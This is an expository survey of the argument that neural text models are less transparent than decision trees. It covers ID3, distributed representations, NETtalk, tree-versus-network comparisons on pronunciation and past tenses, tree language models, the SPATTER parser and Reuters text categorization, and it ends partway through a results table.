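# Are neural text models less transparent than decision trees? The criticism of distributed representations and the replies to it

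## Decision trees, distributed representations and the criticism

Decision trees and neural networks are two kinds of model that a computer can fit to examples. Both can sort pieces of text, for instance reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A decision tree reaches its answer through a sequence of tests. Each test looks at one feature, meaning a property of the input, such as whether a certain word occurs. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units to produce a number that stands for the answer. Anyone can follow the tests in a small tree, but the numbers inside a network have no labels, and critics have objected to neural models for this reason since the 1980s. Large language models are also neural networks, so the criticism applies to them as well as to the small models it was first aimed at.

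### How a tree grows

In the early 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that worked from explicit rules, by interviewing specialists. An interview yielded a few rules a day, and a hard task could need thousands. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986), the classic account of tree learning, describes ID3, a program that avoided this labour by getting its rules from examples and still wrote them in a form people could read.

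Quinlan's example uses fourteen Saturday mornings. Each has four attributes (outlook, temperature, humidity and wind) and a label marking it as suitable or unsuitable for an unnamed activity. Nine are suitable and five are not. ID3 measures, in bits, how mixed the labels in a group are. If a share p of the group is suitable, the measure is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when all the labels are the same and 1 when they split evenly. For these fourteen mornings, it is 0.940.

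The program then tries each attribute as the first test. Splitting by outlook gives five sunny mornings (two suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable). The average uncertainty within these groups, weighted by their size, is about 0.694 bits, which is 0.246 bits less than before the split. Quinlan calls this reduction the information gain. The gain is 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so outlook becomes the first test. ID3 repeats the procedure inside each group until every group contains only one label. The overcast mornings need no further test. Humidity separates the sunny mornings perfectly and wind separates the rainy ones, so the finished tree tests outlook, humidity and wind, but not temperature.

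To use a decision tree, a person starts at the top and follows the branch that fits the input at each test until they reach a label. The tests along the way are the input's path. A sunny morning's path has two tests, and an overcast morning's has one, whatever the humidity and wind.

ID3 picks the best test at each step and never revisits that choice, which Quinlan admitted cannot guarantee the best tree. Quinlan preferred the simpler of two trees that both fit the examples, partly because a needlessly complicated tree is suspect as an explanation of the data. Quinlan's later program, C4.5, acts on that preference. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that C4.5 grows a tree and then prunes it, replacing branches with simpler ones where this barely increases the estimated error. C4.5 also handles numerical features by testing whether a value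 is above or below a threshold.

### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is made of units that do arithmetic, rather than the readable tests of a decision tree. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this sum into 0.70. Many networks use a simpler function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

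A neural network consists of layers of units. The input layer holds the features, the output layer holds the answer, and the units in the hidden layers between them are the network's neurons. In the standard layout, every neuron receives the activation of every unit in the layer before it. Training starts with small random weights and gradually adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to the right answers.

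Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning, explain that the middle layers are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the output should be but not what those layers should compute. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron will represent, so if it turns out to stand for something a person can name, people discover this only after training.

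### Local and distributed representations

The simplest way to represent things in a neural network is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and grant that it is easy to build and understand, since the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge. They argue instead for distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and "each computing element is involved in representing many different entities". Liu, Lin and Sun (2020), in *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing*, trace this definition to a technical report that Hinton wrote in 1984 and still quote it as the essential idea behind how modern systems represent words.

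Distributed representations are attractive partly because they can represent more things with the same number of units. With n units that are either on or off, a local scheme, which uses one unit per thing, can represent n things, while a distributed scheme can use up to 2ⁿ patterns. Twenty units therefore give 20 local representations or up to 1,048,576 patterns. However, local units can show any selection of their things at once, whereas two distributed patterns combined on the same units become hard to tell apart. Work since 2020 on superposition concerns a similar saving, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

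Hinton and colleagues calculated the gain for a more realistic case, recording a feature's position in a space of k dimensions. A local scheme divides the space into small separate zones with one unit each, and its accuracy grows only as the kth root of the number of units. A distributed scheme uses large, overlapping zones, so each point falls in many of them and the feature's position lies where all the active zones overlap. With n zones of radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to n × rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit alone gives less precise information. The method stops working when many features are close together, because each unit then responds to several of them at once.

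Sharing units also makes a network generalise. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, training the network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions changes connections that the gorilla pattern also uses, so the network's predictions about gorillas change without further training. A local scheme needs an extra mechanism to do this.

The same sharing makes the network hard to read. In a small simulation in the chapter, Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen meanings through 20 middle units. There were enough middle units to give each word its own, but training spread every word over many units and used every unit for many words, so no single unit held a given word. After long training the network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one middle unit made several words slightly less reliable instead of erasing one. In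 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, apply the distinction to text. Their local code gives each of six symbols (four words and two brackets) its own position in a list of six numbers. Their distributed code describes the same symbols with three numbers, which count vowels, consonants and other characters, so that "mouse" becomes 3, 2, 0. This code is shorter and places "mouse" nearer to "cat" than to "a", but it gives both brackets the same code, so they can't be told apart. Each number still has a plain meaning, which shows that a distributed representation can have properties we can name, although a person chose the properties here and nobody chooses them in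 a trained network.

### "Not good", worked both ways

The four reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" are enough to compare the two kinds of model. Let g be 1 if the review contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and let n now be 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The favourable reviews are "good" and "not bad", the two in which exactly one of g and n is 1.

A decision tree for this task has three tests. The top one checks for "good", and each branch below it checks for "not", so any single review passes through two tests. The tree is easy to draw, but information gain does not help to find it. Two of the four reviews are favourable, so the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. Splitting on either word leaves one favourable and one unfavourable review in each half, so the gain is 0 bits and the two words tie for the top test. A program that requires a gain for every split would stop without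 making any.

A single neural unit cannot do the task. Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969 for the logical function "exclusive or", which has the same structure. The word "good" has to raise the output when "not" is absent and lower it when "not" is present, but a fixed weight can do only one of these. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem. The network below is Goodfellow and colleagues' network for exclusive or, with "good" (g) and "not" (n) as its inputs. Its hidden units are h1 = max(0, g + n) and h2 = max(0, g + n − 1), and its output is h1 − 2h2.

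| Review | g | n | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | favourable |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | unfavourable |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unfavourable |
| not bad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | favourable |

The answers agree with the tree's on all four reviews. But h1 represents neither word, and it doesn't represent sentiment either, because it is 1 for both favourable reviews, 2 for one unfavourable review and 0 for the other. Raising h1 makes the output more favourable only while h2 stays at zero, so someone who saw only h1 could not tell what a high value means for the answer.

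These units can be named from their weights. The unit h1 counts how many of the two words occur, and h2 is active only when both do. Working this out took a little effort, even though the network has only two neurons and whole-number weights. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training would usually not find a solution this clean. They add that other, equivalent solutions exist and that the starting weights affect which one training reaches.

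One such alternative uses two different hidden units, max(0, g − n) and max(0, n − g), and adds them. The outputs are again 1, 0, 0 and 1, but one neuron is active only for "good" and the other only for "not bad", so each favourable review has its own neuron. This report calls this the separating network and the one in the table the counting network. They behave identically on these inputs, but only the separating network has neurons that a reader would label at a glance.

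### The argument against networks

By the early 1990s the complaint was commonplace. Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, counted "their low degree of human comprehensibility" among the major shortcomings of networks that often outperformed older methods. Craven's thesis gives the reasons in more detail. Set out in steps, and with the comparison to trees made explicit, the argument runs like this:

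1. Every test in a decision tree has a name in the terms of the problem, such as "contains 'not'" or "humidity is high".
2. Any one answer depends only on the tests along one path, and these are usually few.
3. A person can check each of those tests against the input alone, without looking at the rest of the tree.
4. A neuron in a distributed representation has no such name, and what its activation means for the answer depends on the activations of other neurons.
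5. Therefore a person can follow how a decision tree arrived at an answer and cannot follow how a neural network did.

A reader can check each test in a decision tree on its own, but what the result implies can depend on the other tests. In the tree for the four reviews, finding "not" leads to "unfavourable" on one branch and to "favourable" on the other, depending on the test above. Trees have interactions between features just as networks do, with the advantage that a reader can see them in the path.

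Both critics qualify their claims about neurons. Thrun says that single hidden units in a distributed representation "typically" do not stand for clear logical entities, and Craven says that meaningful features are "often" spread over many units while each unit takes part in many features. These are generalisations about what training tends to produce, and one can only tell whether they hold for a particular network by inspecting it. The separating network is a small example in which a reader would be able to name the neurons.

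The word "opaque" also covers three complaints that need different answers. One is that the parts have no names. Hinton and colleagues conceded something close to this when they wrote that dedicating a unit to one concept helps the theorist see what the parts of a network stand for. But they also warned that a person who has wired up a network by hand and labelled every unit may still not understand it if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences between units. Such understanding, they wrote, "can often be illusory". Nor do neurons need names for the information in a network to be recoverable. Ferrone and Zanzotto separate "human-interpretable" representations, where every dimension has a specific meaning, from those that are merely "decodable", where the dimensions may be obscure but some procedure can still recover the symbols from the whole.

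A model's size is a separate obstacle to understanding it. Craven remarks that a single weight is usually not hard to understand, and that the difficulty comes from having hundreds or thousands of them, a typical number in 1996. A network with a billion neurons would be too large for a reader to understand even if every neuron had a clear label, and so would a decision tree with a million tests.

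The remaining criticism is that nobody can prove that a given explanation describes the real cause of the output. Suppose someone explains the favourable answer to "good" by saying that the network found "good" without "not". This is true of the separating network, which has a neuron that responds to exactly that combination, but false of the counting network, whose hidden layer holds the same two numbers, 1 and 0, for "good" and for "not bad". That layer records that exactly one of the words "good" and "not" is present, but not which one. The explanation fits the answer equally well in both cases, and comparing inputs with outputs could not show which network it describes. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Practical trust in a network depends on it. Towell and Shavlik wrote in 1991 that without explanations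 it is hard to be confident in a network's reliability on a real-world problem, and an explanation that merely fits the answer adds little confidence.

### Three senses of transparency

Critics and defenders of neural networks long used "interpretable" without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to fix this by distinguishing three senses in which a model can be transparent.

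A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to get from the input and the model's parameters to the answer. Lipton notes that the total number of tests in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A tree may therefore be too big to take in as a whole even though each answer is easy to trace by hand.

Decomposability requires that each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, have its own intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that could be described as all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A tree fails this requirement if its tests use anonymous or heavily engineered features, because those inputs have no intuitive explanation.

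Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, training provably converges on a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Tree learning falls between the two. Each step of ID3 is simple to state, but the procedure can miss the best tree, and on the four reviews it does not determine which word to test first.

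The complaint about nameless parts concerns decomposability, and the one about too many parts concerns simulatability. Lipton used these definitions to argue that a decision tree is not transparent merely because it is a tree, and critics of networks have had to answer that claim since. The worry about real causes fits none of the three senses of transparency, because it concerns the explanation and not the model. It hardly arises for a single decision tree, because the path a person reads is the computation the program ran. An explanation of a network is usually made separately and afterwards, and it can be wrong. Lipton discussed this problem in connection with the European Union's proposed right to an explanation of automated decisions, and listed as an open question how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

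## The first tests of trees against networks on text, 1986 to 1995

In 1986 researchers began to search trained networks for neurons whose role a person could name. They trained these networks with back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Over the next few years, researchers also trained networks and decision trees on the same English words, which made it possible to compare their accuracy and what a reader could learn from them.

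### Neurons with names

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on the relationships in two twelve-member families with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Twelve relationships, such as father and aunt, give 104 facts. The network receives a person and a relationship, for instance Colin and "aunt", and has to activate the output units for the right relatives. Every person has a separate input unit, so nothing in the input shows who is Italian or who is old. These 24 units feed six neurons, which have to represent all 24 people as patterns of activity.

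Hinton then examined the weights between the people and the six neurons. One neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level of activity, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The training facts mentioned none of these properties. No neuron in the group recorded a person's sex, which is surprising because the relationships included aunt and uncle. Hinton's explanation was that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female whoever her nephew is. One of the neurons for relationships predicted only the sex of the answer.

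Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and kept four for testing. It got all four right in one run and three in another that started from different weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of this network, gives only the perfect score.

To make the weights readable, Hinton also had the program shrink every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. The network learned the examples in 573 sweeps without this shrinkage, but the weights that Hinton interpreted came from a run of 1,500 sweeps with it. The shrinkage could also make neurons harder to label, because it sometimes led training to split one job between two neurons. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two neurons with half-sized weights incur a smaller penalty than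 one with full-sized weights, since (w/2)² + (w/2)² is half of w².

Hinton suggested listing the people who activate a neuron, to avoid arguing about whether it really "means" old. On this reading, a neuron divides people into two sets, much as a test in a decision tree divides examples. However, a neuron can be half active, and the network's answer depends on all the neurons together. Hinton admitted that scientists would not normally accept a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" if working out its predictions took heavy computation.

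Rumelhart and colleagues explained one small trained network completely. It has six inputs, each on or off, and detects whether the pattern is the same read forwards and backwards. Each of its two hidden neurons gives mirrored positions equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero. A negative bias then keeps both neurons off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, stays on. The weights on each side of the middle are in the ratio 1:2:4, so every half-pattern has a different sum and only its mirror image can cancel it. At each input, the two neurons' weights have opposite signs, so any asymmetrical pattern turns one neuron on, and that neuron switches the output off. Neither neuron has an obvious name, since each responds to 28 of the 56 asymmetrical patterns, but a reader can see exactly why the network works.

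### Patterns across neurons in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, tried a harder task. English spelling is irregular. For example, the "a" is long in "gave" but not in "have". Their network, NETtalk, takes seven letters at a time as input and produces the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, of the middle one. The other six letters provide context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 neurons, which feed 26 output units for stress and for properties of the sound, such as whether it is nasal. The network has 18,629 weights, including biases.

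After training on 1,000 of the most common English words, this network got 95 per cent of their phonemes right. A version with 120 neurons reached 98 per cent. It also got 77 per cent right on a dictionary of 20,012 words without further training, so it had done more than memorize the training words.

About a fifth of the 80 neurons were highly active for any given input. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could easily describe a few of them, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. They therefore looked for order in the whole layer. They calculated each neuron's average activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairings. A clustering program then joined the most similar patterns of activity into groups, and those groups into larger ones.

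The largest division separated vowels completely from consonants. Vowel patterns grouped mainly by letter, while consonant patterns grouped more by sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no neuron in one network matched a neuron in another, but the groupings were the same except in some details. They concluded that researchers should look for stable properties in groups of cells rather than in single cells.

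This was early evidence that a distributed representation can be organised in a way people recognise even when few of its neurons have names. The split between vowels and consonants is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the output code already marks vowels with a level of stress and consonants with arrows that point towards the stressed vowel. The groupings also describe averages, so they show which pairings the network treats alike but not how it produces the sound of a particular letter. A path in a decision tree does show this. Other researchers, including Thrun and Craven, later tried to convert trained networks into readable rules.

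### Decision trees on the same words

Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995), in *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, applied ID3, Quinlan's tree-learning program, to NETtalk's task. They kept the seven-letter window and the 26 outputs, treating each output as a bit, with 21 bits for the phoneme and five for the stress. ID3 grew a separate tree for each bit, with tests such as whether the third letter in the window is an "l". The backpropagation network learned all 26 bits together through one hidden layer. A decoding step then replaced each model's 26 values with the nearest of 324 legal combinations of phoneme and stress.

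Dietterich and colleagues drew 1,000 training words and 1,000 test words at random from a dictionary of 20,003. They compared networks with 40 to 180 neurons on 200 of the training words and chose 160 neurons. A letter counted as right only if both its phoneme and its stress were right, and a word only if all its letters were. By this standard, a model that gets each bit right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 26 bits of a letter right 77 per cent of the time and a seven-letter word right only 16 per cent of the time.

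Over five trials, the trees got 65.2 per cent of letters and 10.2 per cent of words right, and the network got 71.3 and 15.1 per cent. The gap was wider for stress (76.5 against 81.7 per cent) than for phonemes (79.1 against 81.3). Each method also got some letters right that the other got wrong. In one trial with 7,242 test letters, only the network was right on 873 and only the trees were right on 512.

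Dietterich and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the gap. The first was overfitting, in which ID3 would have fitted accidents of the training words. They tried stopping the trees' growth early, pruning them and turning them into simplified rules. The score in the main trial fell from 65.6 per cent of letters to 64.8, 62.4 and 65.1 per cent respectively, although the pruned trees had also learned from only 800 words. Seven letters are enough to determine the pronunciation of 98.5 per cent of the dictionary's words, so the examples contained few contradictions for a tree to overfit. Quinlan had preferred simpler trees partly because they make better explanations, but simplifying them did not improve accuracy here.

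The sharing hypothesis was that the network did better than ID3 because all 26 outputs used the same neurons. To test it, Dietterich and colleagues trained 26 separate networks, one for each bit, and tried to match the shared network's error on the training words. They succeeded only when they cut the training set to 50 words. For one bit, hundreds of attempts with 100 words failed. With 50 words, the separate networks got 46.3 per cent of letters right and the shared network 49.2 per cent, so sharing helped the network both to learn and to generalise. But if sharing explained the difference from ID3, removing it should have made the network's pattern of right and wrong answers more like the trees'. Instead, the correlation between them fell from 0.54 to 0.50, and it fell in all five repetitions.

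The remaining explanation was the statistics hypothesis, that the network's continuous numbers captured frequencies that the trees' yes-or-no answers lost. Rounding the network's outputs to 0 or 1 before decoding reduced the share of letters it got right from 70.6 to 67.7 per cent. Dietterich and colleagues then gave both models some of these frequencies through the decoding step. "Observed" decoding allowed only combinations of phoneme and stress that had occurred in the training words, and broke ties in favour of the most common combination. "Block" decoding also used the known pronunciations of common letter sequences. The table shows the percentages of correct answers in the main trial.

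| Decoding | Trees, letters | Network, letters | Trees, words | Network, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest legal combination | 65.6 | 70.6 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Observed | 70.1 | 71.5 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Block | 73.3 | 73.7 | 17.2 | 18.5 |

Observed decoding removed most of the gap in letter accuracy, and with block decoding no significant difference remained. Dietterich and colleagues pointed out that any new information would probably help the weaker model more, so the result does not prove that the network had stored exactly these frequencies. Their conclusion had changed since the 1990 conference version, *A Comparative Study of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, in which Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri concluded that improved trees could approach the network but not match it.

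The result matters for the argument about transparency because the information that closed the gap was easy to read, consisting of lists of sounds and how often they occurred. On this task, then, the network's advantage depended only on things that people could write down.

### How readable were the pronunciation trees?

Dietterich and colleagues did not measure transparency, but their figures allow a rough comparison. They converted the 26 trees, which were trained on only 1,000 words, into 6,988 rules, or about 270 per tree. They had removed unnecessary conditions from individual rules, but the final step of combining rules and deleting redundant ones required too much computation to run. The network has 36,826 parameters: 203 × 160 weights into its hidden neurons, 160 × 26 weights out of them and 186 biases. Nobody could hold either model in mind as a whole, so neither is simulatable in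 Lipton's sense.

A single answer is clearly easier to trace through the trees than through the network. To see how the trees pronounce one letter, a reader follows 26 paths, each made of tests on named letters, and then looks up the nearest legal combination of the results. Tracing the network's answer takes 5,466 weights and biases, even though only seven of the 203 inputs are active at a time. Even with the trees, an eight-letter word such as "lollypop" takes 208 paths. Each path explains only one bit, such as whether a sound is nasal, and the reader has to put the bits together.

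Improving the trees' accuracy made them harder to understand. Dietterich and colleagues' best system used ID3 with a 15-letter window, extra information about neighbouring sounds and a 127-bit output code. The codes for different sounds differ in so many places that the decoder can still find the right one when several trees are wrong. After training on 19,003 words, the system got 91.4 per cent of letters and 64.8 per cent of words right. Dietterich and colleagues could not test a similar network because it would have needed too much computing power.

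Most bits in the 26-bit code have phonetic names, but the bits of an error-correcting code do not. Random bit strings improved accuracy about as much as the error-correcting code did. A reader can still follow a path through one of the 127 trees, but it ends in a result such as "bit 83 is 1", which has no phonetic meaning. The system has a distributed representation even though it consists entirely of decision trees, because each sound is represented by a pattern of outputs across many trees and each tree helps to represent many sounds.

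### The past-tense debate

Researchers in the same years also disputed whether rules were needed at all. Many linguists held that speakers' minds contain rules of grammar that they cannot state. In 1986, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, by Rumelhart and McClelland, proposed that a mechanism could behave lawfully although "the rules themselves are not written in explicit form anywhere in the mechanism". They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, not from a plan. They meant their model to do without readable rules, an absence that critics of neural networks treated as a defect.

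Their network turns the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each unit stands for a combination of properties of three neighbouring sounds. One unit, for example, detects a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, so it is active for the "k-a-m" in "came". These units have names, but Rumelhart and McClelland deliberately blurred the code by also activating most units with similar meanings, which helped the network generalise.

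The full network has 211,600 connections, so Rumelhart and McClelland explained it with a miniature that has eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern activates one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8. One of the 18 patterns keeps its 7, which makes it an exception, like an irregular verb. The miniature first learned the exception along with one regular pattern. When training moved on to all 18, it began to apply the rule to the exception too, and needed many more rounds to correct the error. Readers can check this by adding up the weights. They can also see that the network stores the exception by adjusting connections that other patterns use, rather than in a separate place.

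The full network went through similar stages, like children who say "came", then "comed", then "came" again. It first learned ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then 410 more. Rumelhart and McClelland tested it on 86 new verbs. For "weep" it produced both "weeped" and "wept", and for "mail" its answers included "membled". The correct form was among the network's strong answers for 60 of the 72 regular verbs in the test, but it was the only strong answer for 48. In *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, Ling counted ambiguous answers as errors, which gives error rates of 33 per cent on regular verbs, 93 per cent on irregular verbs and 43 per cent overall.

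Pinker and Prince published a long critique in 1988. One of their objections, as Ling reports it, was that the network has nothing that stands for "the verb stem" regardless of the verb. It links sounds to sounds, so it cannot represent the fact that English adds an ending to a stem. This objection concerns what the network can represent rather than its opacity, and it would still apply if every connection had a clear label. Ling also objected to opacity, arguing that people usually cannot read knowledge stored in a large matrix of weights, whereas a decision tree can be rewritten as rules about phonemes.

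In 1991 MacWhinney and Leinbach presented an improved network and challenged their critics to build a symbolic model that did better. Ling and Marinov answered with the Symbolic Pattern Associator, a set of decision trees, one for each position in the past-tense form. Ling later trained these trees and several networks on the same 500 verbs and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the average percentage of past tenses each got right over three runs.

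| Model and code | Regular | Irregular | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, whole phonemes | 82.4 | 23.9 | 76.3 |
| Network, phonetic features | 61.7 | 13.1 | 56.6 |
| Network, one unit per phoneme | 60.3 | 15.0 | 55.6 |
| Trees, phonetic features | 59.4 | 11.7 | 54.4 |

Ling took these results as evidence against distributed representations. They show that a code of phonetic features brought no great benefit here. But the trees lost their whole advantage when they had to use that code, and the network did no better with one unit per phoneme, so the trees' lead came from combining trees with whole phonemes. A code also did not have to be meaningful to work well. In a separate test, trees that used a 46-bit error-correcting code got 77.2 per cent right, close to the 78.3 per cent they got with phonemes.

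Part of the lead also came from an assumption that Ling built into the trees. Suppose a program is trained on the verbs "afford", "eat", "launch" and "leave" and then given "create". None of the training verbs starts with "c", so standard ID3 falls back on the most common answer and starts the past tense with "a" or "l". Ling's program first checks whether copying the input letter would have been right more often on the training verbs. It would have been, so the program copies the "c".

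The copying rule makes a large difference when examples are scarce. In a test on regular verbs alone, with 50 training verbs, Ling's trees got 55.4 per cent right with the rule and 30.0 per cent without it. A network with extra connections for copying got 14.6 per cent, and one without them got 7.3 per cent. With 1,000 training verbs, both kinds of tree and the network with copying connections scored between 92.0 and 93.5 per cent, and the plain network scored 87.3 per cent. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that the trees' advantage lay mostly in learning from few examples.

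The trees did not contain the linguists' rule either. English adds one of three regular past-tense endings, depending on the last sound of the stem. "Talk" takes a "t" sound, "solve" a "d" sound and "extend" an extra syllable. Ling's trees test sounds at fixed positions, so they must learn these endings separately for stems of different lengths. A reader can follow any one path without finding a general statement about stems. Ling and Marinov obtained such statements by processing the trees' rules further, and this step gave the model the category that Pinker and Prince had found missing from the network.

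## Why decision trees lost ground on language, 1989 to 2017

The trees that learned pronunciation and past tenses predicted sounds from a handful of letters or phonemes. Speech recognition and document sorting are harder because the useful evidence can be any of thousands of words, sometimes far back in the text. The criticism of neural networks depends on the assumption that a readable tree could do these tasks about as well, which researchers began to test in the late 1980s.

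### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, which helps a speech recogniser choose between phrases that sound alike. The usual method was the trigram model, which counts how often each word follows each pair of words and ignores everything earlier. In *A tree-based statistical language model for natural language speech recognition* (1989), Bahl, Brown and colleagues instead used a decision tree that could test any of the previous 20 words. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 5,000.

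Bahl and colleagues found that the tree outperformed an equivalent trigram model. Rosenfeld's *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (2000) reports that the tree reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, by 4 per cent. Blending the two models brought a further 9 per cent reduction. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb is that a 5 per cent reduction usually makes no practical difference, and this tree had taken many months to train. A second attempt restricted the tests much more tightly, but the results were again disappointing, and researchers largely gave up on the approach.

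Decision trees struggled with language partly because there are too many possible trees to search. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 words, and a test on just one position can divide the vocabulary into two sets in about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. No program can try them all, so tree-building programs such as ID3 take the best split they can find at each step. Rosenfeld thought that trees much better than n-grams (the family that includes trigrams) probably exist but are hard to find.

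Xu and Jelinek, in *Random Forests in Language Modeling*, compared a decision tree with a trigram model when both used only the previous two words. They trained on about 930,000 words of the *Wall Street Journal* and pruned the tree with a separate sample. The tree did slightly better on that sample, with a perplexity of 158.6 against the trigram model's 160.1, but much worse on new text, with 163.3 against 145.0.

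These trees can also be very large. Filimonov and Harper (2011), in *Syntactic Decision Tree LMs*, trained trees on 35 million words. One that used the previous three words had about 1.8 million leaves, compared with the 6,988 rules from the pronunciation trees, and its structure alone took up nearly 200 megabytes after compression. If such a tree were balanced, each path would have only about 21 tests, so a patient reader could still trace one prediction. But each test checks whether a word belongs to a set that the program has put together, and the first test divides nearly the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 words in two.

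### A parser built from trees

Trees did better at parsing, or working out how the words in a sentence group into phrases. In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, Magerman (1995) built a parser called SPATTER from three tree models. One gives each word a part of speech, another determines how words and phrases join their neighbours, and a third labels the phrases.

IBM had spent ten years writing a grammar for the sentences in its computer manuals. When a parser using that grammar was tested on 1,473 new sentences, 69 per cent of its analyses had no phrase that cut across a correct one. For SPATTER, Magerman's decision-tree parser, the figure was 76 per cent after training on 30,800 analysed sentences. Magerman also trained SPATTER on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. On new sentences of up to 40 words, 86 per cent of the phrases it proposed were correct, and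 it found 86 per cent of the correct phrases.

One likely reason trees worked here and not for predicting words is that each decision has few possible answers. The *Journal* sentences use 46 parts of speech and 27 phrase labels, so a leaf needs far fewer examples than it would to estimate probabilities for thousands of words.

Magerman illustrates the method with an easy-to-read tree that first tests which word it has to classify. If the word is "bear", the tree tests the part of speech of the previous word, and after a determiner such as "the" it gives "noun" a probability of 0.8. SPATTER's actual trees use only yes-or-no tests, so a clustering program first gives every word a 30-bit code, and the trees test one bit at a time. Each bit divides the whole vocabulary in two, and nobody chose or named the divisions. Some of the word groups that such programs find make sense. Corduneanu's *A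 Pylonic Decision-Tree Language Model with Optimal Question Selection* shows one class that includes "plummeted", "soared" and "tumbled" and another that includes "farmer", "teacher" and "driver". Even so, SPATTER's code is a distributed representation of words, just as the error-correcting code for pronunciation was a distributed representation of sounds.

Tracing a whole parse also takes a long time. The average *Journal* test sentence has about 22 words and 17 or 18 phrases. Each word and phrase needs a label and a decision about how it joins its neighbours, which makes about 80 paths to trace. SPATTER chooses the analysis with the highest product of probabilities, so a reader who wants to know why it rejected another analysis has to trace that one as well.

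### Sorting news stories

In 1998 two papers compared decision trees with support vector machines and other learning methods on the same collection of Reuters news stories, with 9,603 for training and 3,299 for testing. *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, by Joachims, used C4.5, Quinlan's later tree program. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*, by Dumais, Platt and colleagues, used a different tree program. In its simplest, linear form, a support vector machine gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a story. Training chooses the weights that separate the stories inside a category from those outside it by the widest margin.

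Both groups scored the methods by the break-even point, where the share of the program's selected stories that belong in a category equals the share of the category's stories that it finds. Over 90 categories, Joachims's trees scored 79.4 per cent, the linear support vector machine 84.2, and more complex ones about 86. On the ten largest categories, Dumais and colleagues' trees scored 88.4 and their linear machine 92.0. The table shows four of those ten categories.

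| Category | Trees, Joachims | Linear, Joachims | Trees, Dumais and colleagues | Linear, Dumais and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 85.5 | 83.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Corn | 87.7 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Acquisitions | 85.3 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| Interest | 49.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 77.7 |

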